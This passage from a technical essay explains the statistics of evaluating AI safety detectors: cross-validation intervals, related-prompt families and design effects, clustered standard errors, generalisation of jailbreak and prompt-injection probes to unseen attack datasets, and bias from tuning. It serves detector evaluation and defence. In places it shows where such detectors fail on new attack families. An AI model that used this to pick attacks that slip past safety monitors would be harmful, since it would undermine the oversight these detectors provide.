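Correlation between folds could account for much of the remaining 21 points, but probably not all of them. Coverage was 56% or 57% in every size group, from data sets with fewer than 200 rows to those with more than 5,000. Roth infers from this that the problem is the variance estimate, not small samples. But half of the data sets had 18 features or fewer, and with thousands of rows and so few features, a stable method such as logistic regression should produce almost the same model in every fold. Coverage in the largest group should then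 approach 76%. Some other factor seems to be lowering it, but the published figures do not show which one.

In a second experiment, Roth compared six kinds of interval on 1,761 data sets, using three repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation. The comparison did not include nested cross-validation.

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fold standard error, normal multiplier | 61.4% | 57.2% |
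| Fold standard error, t multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's variance correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Corrected resampled t | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap of the whole cross-validation | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Fold standard deviation, not divided by √K | 87.4% | 86.5% |

The interval in the last row, which Roth calls Conservative-Z, differs from the method that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend under that name. Roth's version omits the division by √K, which makes the interval about 2.2 times as wide with five folds. Roth recommends it and describes its coverage as about ten points below nominal. But the held-out value is noisy, so even a perfect interval for the true AUC would have covered it only 80–90% of the time, and 87% may be close to the right result. An interval that reached 95% in this test would be too wide for the true AUC.

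The same correction applies to the corrected resampled t-interval, which had about 76% coverage here but was one of the best methods in Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' benchmark. Some of the difference comes from noise in the values treated as the truth, and some may come from using fewer splits or scoring by AUC.

The bootstrap's 22.4% coverage for decision trees may be due more to duplicated rows than to Roth's explanation, that the instability of trees makes the intervals too narrow. A bootstrap sample contains many rows more than once, so when the evaluator splits it into folds, copies of the same row end up in both the training and the test data. A deep tree can memorize these rows, which inflates its score and shifts the whole interval away from the true value. In another of Roth's experiments, decision trees were among the methods that gained most from duplicated rows.

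### From tabular data to safety detectors

These studies used tables of numbers, and none tested a detector built on a language model, so a safety evaluator has to judge which results carry over.

The tests resemble AI safety evaluations in sample size and training method. They cover 50 to 500 observations, the range in which developers of probes and jailbreak detectors often use k-fold scores. The training methods are similar because many safety probes are logistic regressions with a penalty. The arithmetic of training and cross-validation is also the same whether the input numbers describe crops or a model's activations.

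The experiments partly match a probe in their number of features. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran one that resembles a probe quite closely, with 500 observations, two classes, and between 100 and 6,400 features. The features formed 25 groups, with strong correlations within each, and the training method was a tuned lasso. Nested cross-validation and the two other recommended methods all did very well. This is probably the most encouraging result for the invented team if its detector is a linear probe.

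Some probes have far more inputs per item than either study tested. The one in *From Behavior to Mechanism* has about 82, while the highest ratio in either study was about 13. If the activations are strongly correlated, the probe may behave as if it had far fewer inputs. But with 90 observations and 1,000 features, nested intervals missed 13% of the time instead of 10%, and there is no reason to expect them to do better with fewer observations per feature.

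Detectors made by fine-tuning a language model are less like the tested cases. Their training usually involves randomness, and each run takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator will be tempted to use only a few repetitions. Nested intervals did worst for the small neural network in the benchmark, which also combined random training with few repetitions. A fine-tuned detector might be more stable than that network because it starts from a model that already represents language well, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

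Bates and colleagues' classification tests also did not cover low error rates. The true error rates in those tests ranged from 9.5% to 41%, while a good safety detector may make mistakes on 1% of prompts or fewer. A detector with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors in one round of testing on 100 prompts. If it makes none in any of the nested runs, the usual standard error is zero, and the cap on the nested standard error makes that zero too, so the extra computation does not reveal the risk of errors.

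Nested cross-validation also works only for scores that are averages of item losses. As Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note, this rules out popular scores such as AUC and F1. The method therefore could not have produced a confidence interval for the F1 score that Kadali and Papalexakis reported for their jailbreak detector, but an evaluator could use it to compute one for the detector's error rate.

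The largest difference may be that safety prompts are often related to one another, whereas the simulations drew every observation independently and the subsampling experiments picked rows at random. These coverage figures therefore don't show how a nested interval performs on related prompts.

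## When evaluation items are related

The proof behind nested cross-validation assumes that the items in the outer fold are independent of all the others. Safety items often break this assumption because developers produce them in item families, which are groups of items that share a source, template, topic or attack method. A system tends to get the items in a family right or wrong together.

Families of related items cause two problems. If a detector is trained on relatives of its test items, it scores better than it would on unfamiliar attacks. If losses within a family are correlated, the score varies more from sample to sample than the usual standard error implies. Nested cross-validation with random folds solves neither problem. For a finished model, it gives the usual standard error however closely related the items are.

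### Where families come from

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and sets of paraphrases. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Similar wording makes it likely, though not certain, that a model's losses on the prompts agree.

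Some developers pair every attack with every task. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained and tested attack detectors on 18 data sets, including InjecAgent. InjecAgent's 1,054 items pair each of 17 user tasks with each of 62 hostile instructions, so every item shares its user task with 61 others and its hostile instruction with 16 others.

Matched pairs can have the opposite effect. XSTest, which *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* used in 2026, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that serve as contrasts. If a detector reacts to wording that both prompts in a pair contain, it will give both the same label and be right about only one. The losses within a pair are then negatively correlated, so the usual interval for the overall error rate is slightly too wide.

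Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of bad responses also matters because users receive individual responses, but the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad.

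The turns of a conversation are related in the same way, because a model that has started to comply at one turn will often continue at the next. In an example from Kaur, an expert tries a hundred attacks, basing each on the result of the last. Kaur counts these as one trial instead of a hundred.

Items can also share an author. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats texts by the same person as a family, and the same reasoning applies to prompts written by the same language model. If one model wrote every item in an evaluation, you cannot tell from the losses how much the score would change with a different author.

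### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the losses within a family agree. It is the share of the variance that lies between families:

ρ = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families)

If ρ is 1, the model fails on either all or none of the items in each family. If ρ is 0, its failures are no more alike within families than between them.

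Suppose that n items form families of g items each, that every loss has variance σ², and that different families are independent. In the double sum that gives the variance of an average, each loss pairs once with itself and g − 1 times with a relative. Each pair of relatives has a covariance of ρσ², so

Var(ē) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

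Suppose a team tests whether a finished chatbot refuses harmful requests. It fills each of 50 templates with 20 topics, which gives 1,000 items. The chatbot fails on 20% of them, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 149 independent ones.

The usual standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points, but the true one is 3.27 points. The usual 95% interval, from 17.5% to 22.5%, extends only 0.76 true standard errors on each side, so intervals computed this way contain the true failure rate about 55% of the time. With the correct standard error, the interval would run from 13.6% to 26.4%.

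Adding topics would barely reduce the standard error. With the same 50 templates, it would be 3.10 points even with an unlimited number of topics. Using 100 templates with ten topics each would keep the total at 1,000 items and lower the standard error to 2.43 points.

These figures assume the team wants the failure rate over all templates its source could have supplied. If users will only send these 50 templates with new topics, the differences between templates add no uncertainty. The standard error is then 1.06 points, and the usual interval is slightly too wide.

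*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends the average family size as a reasonable approximation when families differ in size. This works if the sizes are similar, but it can be badly wrong if one template dominates. If every pair of items from the same family has the same correlation, the exact formula replaces g with Σg²/n, where the sum runs over the families. Suppose 200 items consist of nine families of 10 and one family of 110. With ρ = 0.3, the average size of 20 gives a design effect of 6.7, but the correct value is 20.2.

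### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can estimate the true standard error without first estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (e_ic − ē)(e_jc − ē)

Here e_ic is the loss on item i of family c. For each pair of items in the same family, the extra term multiplies the two losses' deviations from the average, then adds up these products. A product is positive when both losses are above average or both are below it. If losses within families are positively correlated, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows. If they are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel.

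Miller computed clustered and usual standard errors for Anthropic models on three public evaluations. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times the usual one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Two other evaluations report the correlation directly. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which individuals language models name, using 120 prompts with 20 answers each. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlations in the first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from Miller's ratios as if all families were the same size.

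| Evaluation | Items per family | Correlation ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| DROP | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |

These examples show that the invented correlation of 0.3 is not extreme, although none of them is a safety evaluation. MGSM is probably the closest comparison for a safety test that translates each harmful request into several languages.

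#### Few families and few failures

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with few families they are too small on average, as are standard errors from a bootstrap that redraws whole families. Language model evaluations often have only two to ten sources. Statistical corrections help, but the results still depend on which sources are in the sample. A small pilot usually can't estimate ρ precisely enough to plan a larger evaluation.

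Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated evaluations with at most 100 questions, grouped into families of related questions. Neither the usual interval nor one based on clustered standard errors had the right coverage in these small samples. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the families had the right coverage at every sample size. Its model gives each family its own success rate and uses another parameter to control how much those rates differ.

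The simulation was demanding because its settings imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within families, twice that of the invented chatbot. It also favoured the Bayesian method, which used the same model and starting assumptions that generated the data. When further tests used mismatched assumptions, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the methods based on a normal approximation. The Bayesian interval is probably the better choice for an evaluation with a few dozen items in a handful of families, but the simulation provides little evidence about a set of 50 families and 1,000 items.

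Rare failures make the problem harder to see. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on none of 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the 520 prompts were instead 52 families of ten whose losses always agreed, the upper bound would be 5.6%, about ten times as high. With no failures, every loss is the same, so the clustered standard error is zero and the data contain no information about ρ. The evaluator has to assume a value for ρ or take one from a similar evaluation. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model with correlated failures instead.

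### What random folds miss in a finished model

The earlier calculation for a finished model gave exactly the usual standard error. If S² is the sample variance of all n losses, (a) averages S²(1/m + 1/(n − m)), (b) averages S²/m, and the rescaled difference is S²/n. These are averages over the shuffles into folds, with the losses fixed, so they hold whether or not the items are independent.

This calculation does not use the template that each loss belongs to. The invented chatbot failed on 200 of 1,000 items. Those failures could be spread evenly over all 50 templates, or they could be all the items in ten templates. Nested cross-validation gives 1.26 points in both cases, apart from noise from the shuffles, and the interval in the worked example still has a coverage of about 55%.

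Random folds miss the extra variance because they divide every template's items among the folds. On average, two of a template's 20 items are in the outer fold and 18 are in the other folds. If the team happened to choose unusually hard templates, the inner estimate and the outer mean both rise, and the gap between them does not reflect this shared increase. The cross term in the proof of the identity behind (a) and (b) is therefore no longer zero.

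### Grouped folds and the repaired procedure

An obvious remedy is to keep each template in one fold. With ten folds, each fold holds five whole templates, so the outer templates are new to the rest of the data. The average squared gap is then

(a) = 0.16 × 6.7 × (1/100 + 1/900) = 0.0119

This correctly includes the differences between templates. But if the evaluator still computes (b) from the 100 individual losses in the outer fold, they get about 0.0015, while the true variance of the outer mean is 0.0107. Subtracting too little noise leaves a standard error of 9.7 points after rescaling. The procedure caps the standard error at √10 times the usual one, which reduces it to 4.0 points. The resulting interval would cover the true rate about 98% of the time, but only because the cap happens to be fairly close to the correct standard error.

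The evaluator must therefore compute (b) by template as well. This means averaging the losses within each of the five outer templates, taking the sample variance of the five averages, and dividing by five. The expected result is 0.0107. The difference between (a) and (b) is now 0.0012, and rescaling it gives 0.00107. The square root of 0.00107 is 0.0327, or 3.27 points, which is the true standard error.

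Both of the procedure's limits should also use the clustered standard error. An upper limit of √K times the usual standard error is too low whenever the design effect exceeds K. With five folds instead of ten, that limit would cut the invented team's estimate from 3.27 to 2.83 points. For a design effect of 40, as in *DiagnosticIQ*, it would still be too low with 20 folds. If the team used ten folds and the clustered standard error, its limits would be 3.27 and 10.4 points.

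Even after these changes, the estimate is noisy. Each (b) comes from only five averages and typically misses its expected value by about 70%. A rough calculation that treats template averages as normally distributed gives the difference between (a) and (b) in one repetition a standard deviation of about 0.006, five times the quantity the team wants to measure. After 200 repetitions, the standard error would typically be between 2.6 and 3.8 points before the evaluator applies the limits. More shuffles would narrow that range, but having only 50 templates would by itself leave a typical error of about 10% in the standard error.

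A team with a finished model can skip the shuffling. When all templates have the same number of items, the repaired estimate, averaged over every possible assignment of templates to folds, equals the sample variance of the 50 template averages, divided by 50. Apart from a small correction for the number of templates, this is also the square of Miller's clustered standard error. The repaired procedure is useful only when the evaluator trains something on the folds.

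Bates and colleagues suggest adapting nested cross-validation to dependent data but leave this to future research. The algebra above gives the right expected variance for equal families that are independent of one another, but it does not guarantee coverage, and none of the earlier coverage experiments tested this version.

### Detectors trained on related items

For a trained detector, families affect the score as well as its variance. Suppose the invented detector's 500 prompts were 50 distinct requests, some attacks and some harmless, each in ten wordings. With random folds, about eight of a prompt's nine relatives would be in the training data when the detector labels it. The score would then measure performance on new wordings of familiar requests. That is useful if users will send such prompts, but it would be weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar requests.

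Roth measured the extreme case, in which the training data contains exact copies of test rows. The copies raised the scores of all six algorithms, and those better able to memorise individual rows gained more. Naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, gained least. The effect on a safety detector may be smaller when the related items are paraphrases rather than exact copies, but a probe with thousands of inputs has plenty of capacity to memorise.

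When related items are split between training and test folds, the estimated score is too optimistic. A wider confidence interval does not correct this, because the interval is still centered on the biased estimate. Nested cross-validation with random folds does not correct it either, because the outer fold also contains relatives of the training items. The outer mean is then as optimistic as the inner estimate, so comparing the two does not reveal the bias. Keeping each family of related items in one fold removes the bias, provided that the evaluator has identified the families correctly.

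#### Two sources of covariance

Grouped folds do not make the losses independent. Relatives still agree with one another, and the detectors still share most of their training data. If f is the covariance of two losses in the same family, the variance of the k-fold score becomes

Var(ē) = [a₁ + (g − 1)f + (m − g)a₂ + (n − m)a₃]/n

As before, a₁ is the variance of one loss. The covariance of two losses from different families is a₂ when they are in the same fold and a₃ when they are in different folds.

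With the earlier invented values, a₁ = 0.09 and a₂ = a₃ = 0.0003. If the prompts also come in 50 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family, then f = 0.018. The usual standard error is 1.34 points. Accounting for shared training alone raises it to 2.19, for families alone to 2.24, and for both to 2.82, so the usual 95% interval covers the training method's average error about 65% of the time. The actual coverage may be lower, because a detector trained on 45 families instead of 450 unrelated prompts probably varies more from one training set to the next, which would increase a₂ and a₃.

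The repaired procedure accounts for both sources. The evaluator treats the family as the unit at every step:

1. Assign whole families to folds, and keep them together in the inner cross-validation too.
2. Compute the squared gap between the inner estimate and the outer mean as before.
3. Compute (b) from the averages of the families in the outer fold.
4. Use the clustered standard error in the lower and upper limits.

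The proof then works with families instead of items. If the outer families are independent of the others, the cross term is zero again, and the result estimates how far the score is from the fitted model's error on new families from the same source. When families differ in size, the outer mean gives larger families more weight, so step 3 needs the clustered formula with a correction for the small number of families. Without that correction, the formula would understate (b) by about a fifth for five families of equal size.

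#### Items that belong to two families

Data sets like InjecAgent do not divide neatly into families, because each item belongs to one group by user task and another by hostile instruction. If the two kinds of relatives have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂, and other pairs are uncorrelated, the design effect is

1 + 61ρ₁ + 16ρ₂

With both correlations at 0.1, an invented value, this is 8.7.

Keeping each user task in one fold would leave every hostile instruction in the training data. To test on both new tasks and new instructions, an evaluator would have to hold out some of each and discard the items that mix old with new. Holding out a tenth of the tasks and a tenth of the instructions gives about 81% of the items for training and 1% for testing, and leaves the other 18% unused. Many teams will have to decide whether new tasks or new instructions matter more for their use.

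### Attack families that are not in the data

Leaving out whole data sets is a stricter test than leaving out templates. Fomin trained probes on 105,000 prompts and compared ordinary 5-fold cross-validation with leaving out one data set at a time. With Llama-3.1-8B activations, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Fomin's conventional test set did not reveal the problem. The held-out prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts, so the AUC was high (0.997). *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, cites other work that reached a similar conclusion about standard splits.

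The gap may arise partly because a detector can learn to recognise the data set instead of the attack. Six of Fomin's data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising one of these is enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points on five data sets with a real mixture of both classes, so it did not come only from the one-sided data sets.

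Data sets can be related too. Fomin merged two, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both use the same system prompts about protecting a password, which left 17 data sets for the test. Fomin also notes that leaving out one data set understates the drop in performance in deployment if the remaining ones used similar methods.

#### How precise is a score over 17 data sets?

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912. The interval is this narrow because the calculation treats 105,034 prompts as independent. Results vary far more across individual left-out data sets, with accuracy ranging from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a set of ordinary instructions.

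Treating the data sets as the units gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. The 17 accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the data sets were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% interval for the average would be about ±8.4 points, compared with ±0.2 points when calculated from the individual prompts. Even ±8.4 may be too small, since the 17 detectors shared most of their training data.

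#### Why no interval covers unknown attacks

The wider interval still assumes that future attack families resemble random draws from the population that supplied the known ones. This may not hold. Researchers choose data sets because they are public and convenient, and attackers look for methods that existing detectors miss. A detector's success on known families may therefore lead attackers to develop new ones that are harder to detect.

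Without some assumption that connects the test to deployment, a good test result puts no upper limit on the error rate in deployment. As Kaur argues, all of a model's failures could occur on a kind of prompt that the test almost never includes but users send often. The model would then pass the test and fail in use. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would not change this.

Suppose the invented detector's interval of 5.7% to 14.3% is correct for known kinds of prompts, but 20% of future prompts come from attack families unlike any in the data. The error rate on those prompts could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the interval for the overall error rate would widen to between 4.6% and 31.4%. Most of that range comes from the prompts about which the team has no data.

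Afendras and Markatou studied a related quantity they call the out-of-source error. They train a rule on one source, test it on another, and take a weighted average of the errors over all pairs of sources. They found an unbiased estimator of this error but proved that its variance has no general unbiased estimator. In their definition, the new item comes from one of the known sources, so even a perfect estimate would not describe the error on a source that nobody has sampled. Their rule also learns from only one source, whereas a team would normally deploy a detector trained on all of them.

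Leaving out attack families can still show that a detector fails to generalise. Fomin's probes were not trained on the InjecAgent data set. The probe that used activations from Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one that used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Both had near-perfect cross-validation scores, so an evaluator could not have predicted this difference from those scores alone.

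A team could also train the detector on older attack families and test it on the newest ones. Roth found that random folds inflated the AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, because they mixed later items into the training data. A split by date would show how well the detector performed after one past change in attackers' methods, though the next change could be larger. Fomin likewise cautions that leaving out data sets does not measure robustness against attackers who adapt to the detector.

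## Tuning and comparing detectors on the same items

So far the invented team has trained one kind of detector in one fixed way, but most teams try several versions and score them all on the same labelled prompts. The best score usually overstates how well that version would do on new prompts, because part of its lead is luck. Nested cross-validation for tuning, which is older than the interval method of the same name, removes this bias when a program chooses the version. It does not correct the standard error or the bias from choices people make after seeing the results.

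### Choosing a layer and a threshold

Suppose the team's detector is a linear probe that can read any of eight layers of the monitored model and use any of five thresholds, which makes 40 settings. The simplest approach is to run 10-fold cross-validation for every setting and report the lowest error rate. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, call this flat cross-validation. It uses each prompt both to choose the setting and to score it.

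Nested cross-validation for tuning separates the two jobs:

1. Set aside one fold of 50 prompts as the outer fold.
2. Divide the other 450 into five tuning folds of 90. For each layer, train five probes, each without one tuning fold, and store their outputs on the left-out prompts.
3. Apply all five thresholds to the stored outputs and pick the layer and threshold with the fewest errors.
4. Train a probe at the chosen layer on all 450 prompts, apply the chosen threshold to the outer fold, and record the 50 losses.

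After each fold has been the outer fold once, the score is the average of the 500 outer losses. It might be 10.4%, compared with 8.8% from flat cross-validation.

The ten rounds may choose different settings. Seven might choose layer 14 and three layer 16, so the 10.4% describes the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, and not a probe at layer 14. To build the detector it will deploy, the team chooses a setting again using all 500 prompts, then trains on all of them.

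The usual standard error, 1.37 points here, still leaves out the covariances between losses, and tuning may increase them. If two layers are nearly tied, replacing one training prompt can change which layer is selected, and therefore change the detector's verdicts on many new prompts.

### Combining the two nested procedures

To get a reliable score and interval, the team can treat tuning as part of training and apply the interval procedure to both steps together. Each time the procedure trains a detector, it first chooses a layer and threshold by cross-validating within that detector's training prompts. In the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, nested intervals did well with a tuned lasso, which suggests that the combination can work.

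Combining tuning with the interval procedure takes a lot of computation. Trying eight layers with five tuning folds takes 40 fits, and the final fit makes 41. The thresholds need no extra training. With ten outer folds, nested cross-validation for tuning alone therefore takes 410 fits. The interval procedure alone takes 11,000 fits after removing duplicates, and adding tuning turns each of those into 41, for a total of 451,000. At 0.05 seconds per fit, the running time rises from about nine minutes to just over six hours, which is still practical for a linear probe. For a fine-tuned detector that takes ten minutes to train, the combination would need more than eight years of processor time. A team using such a detector would do better to fix its settings in advance, using other prompts.

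### Evidence that tuning flatters a score

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested flat cross-validation on simulated data sets. Each had 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 features with the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validation error, and the minimum was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets for one kind and in 38% for the other. When they repeated the tuning inside each outer training set, the estimate came very close to the error on independent test data.

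Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. They drew 1,000 data sets of 64 items each and tuned a classifier with a separate scale setting for each feature. The average cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps because the tuning was fitting peculiarities of the sample. To avoid a biased score, they repeated the tuning every time they fitted a model to a new sample. They credit this "double cross" to a 1974 paper by Stone. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone as the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

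Roth measured the inflation on about 2,000 real tabular data sets. Picking the best of ten configurations by test score gave an AUC 0.040 higher on average than picking one at random, and the score rose in 92% of data sets. The gain was 0.022 with five configurations and 0.044 with 19. Roth also measured the gain from training with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. The table shows both effects at different sample sizes.

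| Rows used | AUC gain, best configuration | AUC gain, best seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

Part of the gain from choosing a configuration is real, because some configurations are better than a random pick. That part does not shrink with more data, and the gain was still 0.035 at 100,000 rows. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain was noise at around 2,000 rows and about 10% at 10,000. This estimate assumes that all seeds produce equally good models, so any gain from picking a seed is luck.

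The table is weak evidence for Roth's conclusion that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows. If the noise shrank in proportion to 1/√n, going from 2,000 to 5,000 rows would reduce it by about a third, but the measured gain from picking the best seed fell by almost 90%. Some of that drop may reflect a change in the data sets, since the figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 data sets and those for larger sizes from only 152. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Roth reports an average gain of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, without reconciling the two.

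Logistic regression showed no seed inflation in the random-forest comparison because it reaches the same solution from any seed. Seed inflation is therefore of little concern to a team using a logistic probe, unlike a team that fine-tunes a language model. A team that fine-tunes must also decide when to stop training, and using the test data to decide raised the AUC by 0.008 on average.

Standardising features on all the data at once, instead of separately for each training set, made no measurable difference on average. Selecting features on all the data was harmless when there were many more rows than features. But in 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows, selecting features this way raised the AUC by 0.018 on average and by up to 0.10. Probes usually have far more features per row than that, so an evaluator who preselects activations should do so using only the training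 data in each fold.

### Choosing a detector and reporting its score

Wainer and Cawley argue that nesting is usually unnecessary for choosing a classifier. They split each of 115 data sets in half six times, used flat and nested cross-validation on one half to choose among 12 tuned algorithms, and tested the chosen algorithms on the other half. The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, against 8% expected by chance. With only the three strongest algorithms as candidates, they agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy between the chosen algorithms was typically smaller than the error in the accuracy estimates.

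A bias that lowers every candidate's error rate equally does not change how they rank. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict molecular properties, adds that selection bias may be negligible when an evaluator compares only a few stable models.

The argument weakens when some candidates have many more settings than others. Wainer and Cawley's algorithms each had one to three settings. Even so, gradient boosting, which had one more than its two main rivals, ranked first by flat scores but third by nested scores. Their data sets included no text classification. When there are few items, a difference smaller than the estimation error can still be several points.

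Flat cross-validation may well pick the right layer for the invented team, but the team would still report an error rate of 8.8% when the true rate is probably nearer 10.4%. Wainer and Cawley accept that flat scores are too optimistic. They limit their advice to practitioners who want a good classifier, and exclude scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. A team could reasonably use flat cross-validation to choose its detector and nested cross-validation to estimate the error rate it reports.

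### The difference between two detectors

Two detectors scored on the same prompts tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Comparing them prompt by prompt removes this shared difficulty and gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Let dᵢ be detector B's loss on item i minus detector A's. The average of these differences, d̄, equals the difference between the two error rates. If the items are independent and both detectors are already trained,

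Var(d̄) = [Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B)]/n

Treating the two detectors' scores as if they came from independent samples leaves out their covariance. When both detectors tend to do worse on the same prompts, the covariance is positive, and leaving it out makes the standard error of the difference between their scores too large.

With losses of 0 and 1, dᵢ is 0 whenever the detectors are both right or both wrong. If only A is wrong on u items and only B is wrong on v items, then d̄ = (v − u)/n and

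SE² = [(u + v)/n − ((v − u)/n)²]/n

When two detectors are scored on the same prompts, the difference between their error rates depends only on the prompts where exactly one of them is wrong. In an invented example, detector A makes 50 errors on 500 prompts (10%) and detector B makes 60 (12%). They disagree on 40 prompts, with A alone wrong on 15 and B alone wrong on 25. The paired standard error of the difference is √[(0.08 − 0.0004)/500], or 1.26 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent samples gives √[(0.09 + 0.1056)/500], or 1.98 points. The 95% interval for B's error rate minus A's runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points when paired and from −1.9 to 5.9 when unpaired.

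Miller recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and expects it to help even when the models are unrelated. When the two losses have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between them. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half. The correlation in the invented example is 0.59. To compute the paired interval, readers need either item-level losses or a published correlation, so Miller asks developers to report the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error. When prompts are related, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the differences instead of the losses.

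#### Overlapping intervals

The separate 95% intervals for A and B run from 7.4% to 12.6% and from 9.2% to 14.8%. Their overlap does not show that the detectors are equally good. If the detectors had disagreed on only 20 prompts, with A alone wrong on 5 and B alone wrong on 15, their error rates and separate intervals would be the same. But the paired interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7 points, which would be evidence that A is better.

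Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the scores differ, even for independent samples. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. A paired interval that contains zero does not show that the detectors are equal. In the original example, B could still be as much as 4.5 points worse.

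#### Training overlap in a comparison

If the team trains both detectors on the folds, the paired formula ignores the covariances between differences on different prompts. Some of this covariance cancels, because a poor batch of training prompts that harms both detectors equally does not affect the difference. But an average remaining covariance of only 0.0001 would raise the standard error in the example from 1.26 to 1.61 points.

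The central limit theorem that Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 also covers comparisons, with the loss replaced by the difference between two losses. The training methods must then be stable relative to the variation in that difference, and this variation becomes very small when the methods are nearly alike. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) proved that this condition can fail even when each method is stable on its own. They compared two lasso fits with slightly different penalties on simulated data in which four of ten features affected the outcome. Intervals for each fit alone had accurate coverage, but intervals for the difference contained the true value far less often than they should have.

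More data did not make the lasso comparisons stable, because the variance of the difference shrank like 1/n² while the effect of replacing one training item shrank more slowly than the theorem requires. This happens because the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so replacing one item can move an irrelevant feature's coefficient across the cutoff and change how the two fits differ. Ridge regression has no such cutoff, and its comparisons were stable in the simulations. The results concern squared loss, so they do not show how often the problem affects error counts, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between nearly identical probes.

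The 2025 paper also offers a fallback that requires only a valid interval for each method. The evaluator computes a 97.5% interval for each. The lower limit for the difference is the first method's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper limit is the first method's upper end minus the second's lower end. Each 97.5% interval misses the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval misses the true difference at most 5% of the time. For A and B, the combined interval runs from −4.3 to 8.3 points, about two and a half times as wide as the paired interval.

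A narrower option may be to use nested cross-validation to compute intervals for the differences between the two detectors' losses, training both detectors on the same splits. The identity behind the method holds for any loss, including a difference between two losses. This option would take twice as many fits, and none of the coverage experiments described earlier tested it.

### Reporting the best of several detectors

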